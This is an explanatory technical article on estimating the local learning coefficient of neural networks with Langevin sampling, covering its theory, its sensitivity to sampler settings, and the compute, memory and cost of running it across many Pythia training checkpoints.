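# The compute cost of estimating local learning coefficients across training checkpoints

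## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and why estimate it at many checkpoints?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the data constrain a trained neural network's parameters. The lower it is, the more nearby parameter settings would perform almost as well as the one that training reached. Researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints of one training run to see when it rises, levels off or falls, because these shifts may mark changes in the network's internal structure. Each checkpoint needs a separate computation. In one early study, estimating the LLC across the training of a small language model took far more computing time than training the model.

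A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss measures how badly the network does its task. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on those examples, and adjusts the parameters slightly. If a network has d parameters, we can picture each setting of them as a point in d-dimensional space and the loss as the height of the ground there. This is the loss landscape, and training follows a path downhill through it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one step of training.

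### The volume law

Take a point w* at the bottom of a valley in this landscape, and draw a small ball around it. Now pick a tolerance ε and ask how much of the ball has a loss within ε of the loss at w*. Call that volume V(ε). It shrinks as the tolerance shrinks, and the LLC is the rate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the exponent λ in

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1), as ε goes to 0.

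Here c is a positive constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume scales as ε^λ. The loss in this definition is the average over the whole data distribution, which nobody can compute exactly for a real network.

We can compute λ by hand for a loss with one parameter, u. If the loss is u², it stays below ε while u is between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is 100u², the interval is a tenth as long but still shrinks in proportion to √ε, so λ is still 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the u⁴ interval is 0.2 long, ten times as long as the u² interval, which is 0.02. At ε = 0.00000001, the u⁴ interval is a hundred times as long as the u² interval. If the loss does not depend on u, the interval never shrinks and λ is 0.

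In a model with two parameters, a loss of (u+v)² depends only on their sum, so one can raise u and lower v by the same amount without changing the loss. The low-loss region is a strip along the line u+v = 0, with a fixed length and a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Although the model has two parameters, the data determine only one combination of them. If the loss is instead quadratic in d independent directions, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid. Each axis scales as √ε, so the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ is d/2. Statistical models of this kind are called regular, and d/2 is the highest value the LLC can take.

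| Loss near the minimum | Parameters | Directions with nonzero curvature | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| constant (u unused) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (u+v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u² + v² | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |

Neither of the two middle columns predicts the last one. Counting parameters fails because networks contain directions in which changing the parameters has little or no effect on the output. In a typical case from Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), one column of a weight matrix is zero, so the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any value without changing the output.

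The usual measures of flatness are a better guess, but they also fail. They come from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, the second derivative is zero both in a direction where the loss grows quartically and in one where it doesn't change, so these measures can't distinguish the two. They also depend on the choice of units. Replacing u with 10u′ multiplies the curvature by 100, though the network is the same. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth, invertible change of variables. They also interpret the LLC, λ, as about the number of extra bits of parameter precision needed to halve an already small error.

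Sumio Watanabe, the founder of singular learning theory, defined a learning coefficient for a whole statistical model in 2001, before it was applied to neural networks. The coefficient, λ, appears in the Bayesian free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the average probability that a model gives to n observations across all its parameter settings. For large n the free energy is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest loss the model can reach and λ log n is a penalty for complexity. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the familiar penalty proportional to the number of parameters. Lau and colleagues made the coefficient local by considering only parameters in a ball around one point, so that it describes the solution a training run found, and they showed how to estimate it by random sampling near that point.

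### Why a curve and not a number

The free energy formula gives one reason to follow the LLC through training. Suppose region A of the landscape has a loss 0.01 higher than region B, but an LLC lower by 10. With few observations, the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in loss, and Bayesian inference favours A. Once the number of observations, n, passes about 9,100, 0.01n exceeds 10 log n and inference favours B. The preferred solution then moves from A to B, so the loss drops and the LLC rises. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for looking for stages in ordinary training, but they acknowledge that it is an analogy. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem.

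Estimating the LLC at many checkpoints is also useful in practice because a single estimate can't be checked against a known value. Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their values but have reason to trust the ordering. If they are right, estimates are informative mostly when compared with each other, and neighbouring checkpoints are natural ones to compare.

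The local learning coefficient is defined at a local minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of training usually hasn't reached one. The estimator still returns a number there. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training as long as they kept the sampler close enough to the checkpoint, but they have no theory of why this works.

### Stages in two small transformers

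Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3.4 million parameters and a smaller model, with about 52,000, that did in-context linear regression. The language model consisted of two layers of attention heads, the transformer components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each input to the regression model was a sequence of number pairs generated by a linear rule that changed with every sequence, and the model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next value. The researchers smoothed each curve of LLC estimates, found the plateaus, and called the stretches between them stages. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with these stages.

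| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences; uses token positions |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
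| Language 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Learns the best guess that ignores context |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the pairs in context |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights go to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Both trends continue, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers |
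| Regression 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change |

When the current token has appeared earlier, an induction head predicts the token that followed it then. It relies on previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

The fourth regression stage best shows why the method is useful. The loss fell by only 0.05 over nearly 200,000 steps, so the model would have seemed more or less finished to anyone watching the loss alone, but the LLC estimate fell by 44. The team conjectures that the vanishing weights cut other parameters off from the output, which would turn them into unused directions that contribute nothing to the LLC. Hessian measures of curvature did not detect this change, and they showed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression model.

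Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. That includes the third language stage, which looks less certain in a single run because its drop of 1.57 is small compared with the rises around it. The last language stage was less stable and split in two in three of the five runs.

The team looked for matching changes after drawing the stage boundaries, so some of the matches could be coincidence. It found no matching changes in the final stage of either model. It presents the work as two case studies and claims no causal link. The boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing and the checkpoint spacing. For the language model, the team saved a checkpoint every 10 steps, 5,000 in all, and used every tenth one for most of its analysis. The regression model had 190 checkpoints.

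### Single attention heads

The LLC of a whole network does not show which part of the network changed. Wang and colleagues therefore define a weight-refined LLC, which is restricted to one component, such as an attention head. They apply the volume law to that component's parameters while holding all the others fixed. The LLCs of the components do not generally add up to the LLC of the whole network. For example, with a loss of (u+v)², the LLC is 1/2 whether u, v or both can vary.

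They applied this to the 16 heads of the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types the team had assigned from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads with a high final value had memorized more fixed word patterns, while heads with a low final value did something simple, like induction or matching brackets.

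The two induction heads ended training with almost the same coefficient when Wang and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary text. When they measured it on computer code instead, one head's coefficient was clearly higher, and its curve peaked several thousand steps after the other's. Disabling each head in turn confirmed that the two had formed at different times. The team says it could not have grouped the heads with confidence from their final values alone, which is a fairly direct argument for estimating the whole curve. Tracking heads separately also multiplies the compute required, since each head needs its own estimate at each checkpoint.

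These results are early and not independent of each other. Both papers study the same small language model and share several authors, most of them at the research group Timaeus. In September 2026, Levine still described the programme as based on relatively small networks with preliminary validation.

### Pythia

To go further, researchers need larger models with many saved checkpoints, which few developers publish. The main exception is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which released language models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. The family now includes models as small as 14 million parameters. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens.

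That is a lot of checkpoints for a published model, but they are far apart compared with those in the small studies. The late checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, while Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on only about 5 billion tokens in total. Measured in tokens, that model's third stage would fall between Pythia's checkpoints at steps 256 and 512. The comparison is rough, because larger models trained on larger batches may not develop at the same pace, but a short stage could fall between checkpoints and be missed, however much compute is used for the estimates.

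Researchers also don't always use every available checkpoint. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads in Pythia come to handle ambiguous words, covered all 154 checkpoints for the 14-million-parameter model but only 20 for the larger ones.

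## How does Langevin sampling turn a checkpoint into an estimate?

To estimate the LLC at one checkpoint, researchers draw random parameter settings near it and measure how much higher their loss is, on average, than the checkpoint's own. A small rise means a low LLC. The average only reveals the exponent λ if the draws come from a particular distribution. Lau and colleagues use the localized posterior, in which the probability of a parameter setting w is proportional to

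exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|² ).

Here L(w) is the average loss on n examples and w* is the checkpoint. The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the inverse temperature, nβ, sets how strongly. The second term is a Gaussian pull of strength γ, which keeps the draws from drifting into some other valley. The LLC estimate is then

nβ × (mean loss over the draws − loss at the checkpoint).

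### Why the average loss increase gives the exponent

Suppose there is no pull and the volume law holds exactly around w*, so that the settings with excess loss below ε fill a volume of cε^λ. Differentiating this, the volume of settings with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior gives each of those settings a weight proportional to exp(−nβε). The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a density proportional to

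ε^(λ−1) · exp(−nβε).

The excess loss ε follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. Draws are weighted toward low losses, but when λ is larger, the volume of parameter space with excess loss below ε grows faster with ε, so a typical draw has a higher loss. With nβ at 30, the average excess loss is 0.017 for a loss of u² and 0.008 for u⁴. It is zero for an unused parameter, so the draws can distinguish u⁴ from an unused direction, while the Hessian cannot.

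The argument uses the loss over the whole data distribution, but a sampler only has the loss on n examples. With β at 1, a typical draw has an excess loss of about λ/n, which is about as large as the random error in measuring it. Lowering β to 1/log n raises the typical excess loss by a factor of log n, so the error matters less. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate a 2013 theorem by Watanabe that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of infinite data when β is proportional to 1/log n, under certain technical conditions and with the draws confined to a bounded neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy. At β = 1/log n, the average of nL over the draws agrees with the free energy, nL(w*) + λ log n, to leading order, and solving for λ gives the estimator.

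Researchers often choose nβ freely instead of following the theorem. Lau and colleagues did follow it in their largest tests on deep linear networks (stacks of matrix multiplications whose true LLC is known), where a million examples made nβ about 72,000. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) call 1/log n the only principled value for β, but they could not get stable estimates with it on Pythia and set nβ to 30.

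### The sampler, step by step

Nobody can draw directly from a distribution over millions of parameters. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead produces a chain of settings, each a small random step from the last:

w ← w + (η/2) [ −nβ g + γ (w* − w) ] + √η ξ.

The gradient g comes from a small batch of examples, η is the step size, and ξ contains one independent standard normal random number per parameter. The three parts of the update move w in a direction that lowers the loss, pull it back towards the checkpoint and add noise. The noise keeps the chain from settling near a minimum, as it would in ordinary training. Over a long run, the chain visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's probability under the localized posterior.

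The whole procedure goes as follows.

1. Load the checkpoint and measure its loss. Lau and colleagues' algorithm uses the full dataset for this, while Urdshals and colleagues used eight batches of 32 sequences.
2. Start several chains at the checkpoint, each with its own random numbers.
3. At every step, take a new batch, compute its loss and gradient, record the loss and apply the update. Computing the gradient already requires the loss, so recording it costs nothing extra.
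4. Discard the early steps, known as burn-in. A chain starts with no excess loss and climbs until its loss levels off, so including the climb would make the estimate too low.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.
6. Average the results of the chains and use their spread as a measure of the sampling noise.

Step 5 also multiplies any error in the checkpoint's loss by nβ. An error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.3 when nβ is 30, and by about 720 when nβ is 72,000. All the chains use the same checkpoint loss, so their estimates can be close together and still all be off by that amount.

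The table describes the settings. The burn-in example comes from Lau and colleagues' work on deep linear networks, and the other examples are the values Urdshals and colleagues used for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Setting | What it controls | If too low | If too high | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size, η | How far each step moves | Chain barely leaves the checkpoint; estimate too low | Numerical error raises the estimate, or the chain diverges | 0.00003 |
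| Inverse temperature, nβ | Weight of the loss | The pull outweighs the loss; estimate too low | Small errors in the loss become large errors in the estimate | 30 |
| Localization strength, γ | Pull towards the checkpoint | Chain can drift to another region, perhaps with a lower loss | The pull outweighs the loss; estimate too low | 300 |
| Batch size | Examples per gradient | Gradient errors act as extra noise | Each step costs more | 32 sequences |
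| Chain length | Steps per chain | Loss has not levelled off; estimate too low | Wasted compute | 100 steps |
| Burn-in | Steps to discard | The climb lowers the average | Few draws remain, so the average is noisy | First 90% |
| Number of chains | Independent repeats | Little or no check on the noise | More compute | 4 |

### A loss with three directions

If the loss is quadratic, we can calculate the estimate exactly. Suppose that moving a distance x_i in direction i raises the loss by ½μ_i x_i², where μ_i is the curvature. The localized posterior is then proportional to

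exp( −½ Σ (nβμ_i + γ) x_i² ),

which is a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβμ_i + γ) in direction i. The average loss increase is ½ Σ μ_i/(nβμ_i + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

estimate = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

A direction contributes almost 1/2 when nβμ is much larger than γ, and almost 0 when nβμ is much smaller. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) give the same formula in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* and note that it equals half the effective number of well-determined parameters, an older statistical quantity.

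Now take three directions: a steep one with curvature 100, a shallow one with curvature 1 and a flat one with curvature 0. Two directions have curvature, so the true LLC is 1.

| nβ | γ | Steep | Shallow | Flat | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.255 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.745 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.745 |
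| 30 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.484 | 0 | 0.984 |
| 72,000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.000 |

The estimate ranges from 0.255 to 1.000, although the loss is the same in every row. Only the ratio of nβ to γ matters here, so the third and fourth estimates are equal. The second row uses the Pythia settings, and the last uses those of the largest deep linear networks. With the Pythia settings, the estimate for this toy loss misses nearly all of the shallow direction's contribution. Real networks have other curvatures, so the size of this shortfall doesn't apply to them. When the ratio is very small, the estimate is roughly ½(nβ/γ) Σμ_i, so it measures total curvature instead of counting directions.

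In the toy example, the estimate levels off at 1 as the ratio grows. Ji and colleagues looked for such a plateau in Pythia-1B by applying the formula to measured curvatures for all 144 of its attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but found none. Over part of the range, each tenfold increase in the ratio raised the result about fourfold, and beyond that it rose even faster, because progressively shallower directions began to contribute. The effect also appears when researchers run the sampler itself. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for a single trained model, and recommends comparing only estimates made with the same settings.

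The pull can reduce a quartic direction's contribution to the estimate even more. For a loss of u⁴ the true LLC is 1/4, but with nβ at 30 and γ at 300 the estimate is about 0.001, because the pull holds u within about 0.06 of zero, where u⁴ is tiny. For the estimate to get close to 1/4, nβ would have to be much larger than γ², which is 90,000.

A weaker pull brings the estimate closer to the truth but makes the chain slower. In the quadratic example, each SGLD step multiplies the distance from the checkpoint by 1 − ηh/2, where h is nβμ + γ, and then adds noise. If ηh exceeds 4, the distance grows at every step and the chain diverges. With nβ at 30 and γ at 300, h is 3,300 in the steep direction, so η must stay below about 0.0012. Even at a safer step size of 0.0001, the variance in the steep direction is 9% too large, and this numerical error raises the estimate.

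The shallow direction needs about 90 steps at that step size to reach 95% of its final variance, but about 970 if γ is 1 instead of 300. With γ at 1, a chain of 100 steps would capture only 27% of that direction's contribution, and the estimate would be far below the 0.984 in the table. So the settings that bring the formula closest to the true LLC also need the most computation.

### Preconditioned SGLD

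The steepest direction limits the step size for the whole network, so a chain can take very long to explore the shallow ones. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks*, address this by giving each parameter its own step size, with a rule borrowed from the training algorithm RMSprop. The sampler keeps a running average V of each parameter's squared gradient and computes a scale G from it:

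V ← αV + (1 − α) g²

G = 1 / (√V + δ)

w ← w + (η/2) [ G (−nβ g + γ (w* − w)) + Γ ] + √(ηG) ξ.

All of these operations apply to each parameter separately. By default, α is 0.99 and δ, which prevents division by zero, is 0.00001. Parameters with smaller gradients take larger steps and receive more noise. Γ corrects for the way G changes as the parameters move. *Sampling via Stochastic Interpolants by Langevin-based Velocity and Initialization Estimation* (2026) shows in a proposition that, with this correction, the sampler's continuous-time version has the same long-run distribution as plain Langevin dynamics. Preconditioning is therefore meant to change how fast a chain explores without changing the distribution it targets.

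Lau and colleagues used a simpler form, with scales set by hand, to test whether rescaling a network's weights changes the estimate. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes neither the output nor the true LLC. They varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same within statistical error. Plain SGLD would have needed impractically small steps for this test.

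But a faster sampler can't remove the estimate's dependence on γ, because the pull penalizes distance in whatever units the parameters have. In the toy example, measuring the shallow parameter in units ten times larger raises its curvature from 1 to 100. At the Pythia settings, its contribution then rises from 0.045 to 0.455.

The method is also limited because it rescales parameters individually, and steep directions often mix several of them. For a loss of (u+v)², the steep direction is u+v and the flat one is u−v. The two parameters have identical gradients, so they get identical scales, and the chain explores the flat direction no faster relative to the steep one. The running average also needs time to converge. If V starts at zero, as in Li and colleagues' algorithm, it reaches only about 63% of its long-run level in 100 steps, which is the full length of a chain on the larger Pythia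 models.

Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD, which Hitchcock and Hoogland found to be the best of five samplers on networks whose true LLC is known. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also uses it, with an agent's regret as the loss, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses it to estimate a related quantity. Plain SGLD is still used at large scale, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which applies it to the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with a step size of 0.0000001.

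### Why an estimate can be negative

An estimate can be negative, even though the exponent it estimates in the volume law can't be. If the loss still slopes downwards at the checkpoint, the chain moves to parameter settings with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. The average loss increase is then smaller than it would be at a minimum, and it may fall below zero.

If the flat direction in the three-direction example has a slope of 0.5, with nβ at 30 and γ at 300, the loss pushes the chain down the slope and the pull holds it back. They balance where the chain has moved nβ × 0.5/γ, or 0.05. On average, that lowers the loss by 0.025, and multiplying by nβ gives a contribution of −0.75. The other two directions still contribute 0.5, so the estimate is −0.25. In general, a direction with slope s and no curvature contributes −(nβ)²s²/γ. Small slopes in many directions add up, and raising nβ increases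 these negative contributions much faster than it improves the count of curved directions.

A positive estimate can contain the same error. With a slope of 0.3, the flat direction contributes −0.27 and the estimate is 0.23. If training then removes the slope without changing any curvature, the estimate rises to 0.50, which would look like a gain in complexity on a plot across checkpoints. Most mid-training checkpoints still have some slope, so part of the movement in an LLC curve may come from changes in slope.

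Even after training ends, a network may not be at a minimum of the loss used for sampling. Lau and colleagues trained some image classifiers with a penalty on large weights but sampled without it. Similarly, a language model trained on mixed text is not at a minimum of its loss on code alone, which matters when researchers estimate LLCs on particular kinds of data.

Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull as remedies. These keep the chain from moving far downhill, but also from exploring the valley properly. In their image-classifier experiments, they removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand, and report that these were too rare to change the curves.

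Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the checkpoint's predictions and those of a modified model. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative elsewhere, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. The estimate then describes how tightly the parameters fix the model's current predictions, whether or not those predictions match the data.

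### Gaps in the theory

The standard convergence proofs for SGLD require step sizes that shrink over time. Their sum must be infinite, so that the chain can travel any distance, while the sum of their squares must be finite. The steps must shrink because each batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. The variance of that error in one update is proportional to η², while the variance of the deliberate noise is proportional to η, so the deliberate noise dominates once the steps are small enough. Lau and colleagues' algorithm keeps the step size fixed. The proofs also describe what happens in very long chains, but Urdshals and colleagues ran theirs for 100 or 200 steps. They list both requirements, shrinking steps and long chains, among the open problems of their method.

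Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied Langevin sampling with a fixed step size on losses with a single bowl-shaped minimum, a much easier case than a neural network. They set the step size in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as was common practice. As the data grew, the chain's long-run distribution stayed close to that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which has no added noise, and did not approach the posterior. Shrinking the steps makes the chain converge, but the error falls at best with the cube root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many steps.

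The risk to LLC estimates is probably smaller than this result suggests. Brosse and colleagues sampled the full posterior, which multiplies the noisy gradient by the number of examples, whereas LLC estimation multiplies it by nβ, which is often far smaller. Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. On a small network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, the two gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that batch noise isn't a serious problem in small models, but it doesn't show whether short chains suffice in large ones.

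Most proofs also assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers. With N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so far from the minimum its gradient grows like distance to the power 2N − 1. Earlier mathematical work had shown that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows this fast. Yet chains that stay near a checkpoint often give good estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland describe explaining this success as an open theoretical problem.

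Even with a perfect sampler, there would be a gap between the estimate and Watanabe's theorem, because the theorem requires a bounded neighbourhood with a hard edge, while the Gaussian pull only makes distant parameter settings unlikely. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two give the same coefficient under some conditions on γ, but they have not proved this or identified the conditions. Computing the coefficient exactly with algebra would avoid sampling, but it is intractable for most networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer for polynomials in two parameters.

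## How much compute do one estimate and a whole training run take?

One LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a data-centre GPU with 141 GB of memory. At that rate, all 154 checkpoints would take 539 GPU-hours, or about 1.3% of the compute used to train the model. But in the small transformers where researchers first looked for stages, estimating the LLC curve took tens of times as much compute as training.

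### Counting the operations

One step of a chain costs about as much as one training step on the same batch, since both compute a loss and its gradient. Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies one number and adds the result to a running sum, once for every token. The forward pass, which computes the loss, therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, does two multiplications of the same size for each matrix. One finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, so that the calculation can continue into earlier layers, and the other finds how the loss depends on the matrix itself. That makes 4 more operations, and 6 in total:

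operations ≈ 6 × parameters × chains × steps × batch size × context length.

The context length is the number of tokens in each sequence. For Pythia-6.9B, Urdshals and colleagues ran 4 chains of 100 steps with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch. Multiplying these gives 26.2 million tokens, and

6 × 6.9 billion × 26.2 million ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Computing the checkpoint's own loss adds 0.7% to the compute used by the chains. It needs only a forward pass over eight batches, or about 524,000 tokens, which takes 7 × 10¹⁵ operations.

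The factor of 6 is an approximation. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside the attention heads, which take an amount of compute that depends on the context length and not on the number of parameters. At this model's size and context length, they add up to 8%. The factor also counts the input embedding, a table that the model looks up without multiplying anything, and excluding it lowers the total by about 3%. The sampler's own work, drawing the noise and applying the pull, takes perhaps a few dozen operations per parameter per step, compared with about 393,000 for the gradient.

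If the 3.5 hours cover all four chains, each step took about half a minute and the GPU did about 86 trillion operations a second. That is roughly 9% of an H200's peak of about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. But it exceeds the chip's peak of 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the matrix multiplications probably ran at reduced precision on the chip's faster matrix units.

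Software probably explains some of the gap. Urdshals and colleagues built their code on TransformerLens, a library that gives researchers access to a model's internal activations and isn't designed for speed. Well-optimized training code can reach around 40% of the 16-bit peak. At that rate, the same method would take about 45 minutes per estimate, rather than the 3.5 hours the team spent, and about 116 hours for the full set of checkpoints.

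### Memory

Preconditioned SGLD stores four numbers for each parameter: its current value, its value at the checkpoint, its gradient and the running average of its squared gradient. Urdshals and colleagues don't report the numerical precision they used, so the totals here are for assumed precisions. At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, Pythia-6.9B needs 110 GB. At 16 bits it needs 55 GB, but the common 16-bit format for neural networks keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can erase small updates to a parameter.

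The GPU also has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. By a common rule of thumb, in 16-bit arithmetic these take about 34 bytes per token, per layer and per unit of the model's width. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a full batch of 65,536 tokens would need about 290 GB, twice the memory of an H200. The usual solution is to process the batch in pieces and add up the gradients, which leaves the number of operations the same. Processing one sequence at a time needs only about 9 GB.

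Hoogland and colleagues say that sampling needs memory for one more copy of the weights than ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It needs no more memory than Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, because Adam stores two running averages for each parameter, while preconditioned SGLD stores one average and the checkpoint's value. A machine that can train a model with Adam can therefore also sample around it. Running the chains one after another takes no extra memory, but running them side by side on one GPU would take three more arrays for each added chain, since only the checkpoint copy can be shared.

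### Larger models

If the chains, steps and batches stay the same, compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The table applies the formula to several model sizes. The 3.5 hours for Pythia-6.9B is the only reported time. The other times assume the same 86 trillion operations a second, and the 70-billion-parameter row is an extrapolation because the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters.

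| Parameters | Steps per chain | Operations per estimate | GPU time per estimate | GPU-hours for 154 checkpoints | Four arrays at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 200 | 5.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10 minutes | 25 | 2.6 GB |
| 410 million | 200 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 25 minutes | 64 | 6.6 GB |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 30 minutes | 78 | 16 GB |
| 6.9 billion | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 hours | 539 | 110 GB |
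| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 36 hours | 5,500 | 1,120 GB |

Going from 410 million to 1 billion parameters increases the compute by only about a fifth, because Urdshals and colleagues used 200 steps per chain for models below a billion parameters and 100 for models at or above that size. The times for the smaller models are probably too low, since small matrices leave much of a GPU idle. At 70 billion parameters, the four arrays would fill nearly all the memory of eight H200s, leaving no room for intermediate results, so a single estimate would need a larger group of connected GPUs or a lower precision.

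The table is also based on the assumption that larger models don't need longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues expect the total number of draws to be between 100 and 10,000, whatever the size of the model. This is only an expectation, and they used 50,000 steps per estimate for their own regression model, which has just 52,000 parameters.

The step sizes in the Pythia study give a reason to doubt that the chains are long enough. They fall from 0.001 for the 14-million-parameter model to 0.000003 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while the localization strength stays at 300. In plain SGLD, a direction with no curvature would need about 10 steps to reach 95% of its final variance at the larger step size, and about 3,300 at the smaller. Preconditioning changes the effective step size for each parameter, so these numbers don't describe the actual chains. But if 3,300 steps were needed, one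 estimate for Pythia-6.9B would take about 115 hours instead of 3.5, and 154 estimates would use over 40% as much compute as training the model. Chain length is the least certain number in this calculation, and the total compute is proportional to it.

### From one checkpoint to a training run

A full set of 154 estimates for Pythia-6.9B processes about 4 billion tokens, while training processed 300 billion. Both use 6 operations per parameter per token, so the full set takes about 1.3% as much compute as training. One estimate uses only as much compute as 12.5 training steps because a chain's batch is much smaller than one of Pythia's training batches. Training between two checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart uses 80 times as much compute as an estimate at one of them.

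Urdshals and colleagues used fewer than the projected 539 GPU-hours because they included only checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. They left out the later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. Pythia has 89 checkpoints in that range, so the estimates for their largest model took at most about 312 GPU-hours. Neither figure includes the runs for tuning the sampler.

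H200 rental prices vary by provider and contract. At an assumed $3 an hour, one estimate costs $10.50 and 154 estimates cost about $1,600. The extrapolated sweep at 70 billion parameters would cost about $16,000. These sums are small compared with the cost of training such models, but they are significant for a student or a small research group, who would also have to pay for any repeated sweeps.

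At 16 bits per parameter, one checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B takes up 13.8 GB, and all 154 take up 2.1 TB. Downloading all of them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little under five hours, or about two minutes per checkpoint. Storing them costs about $43 a month, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

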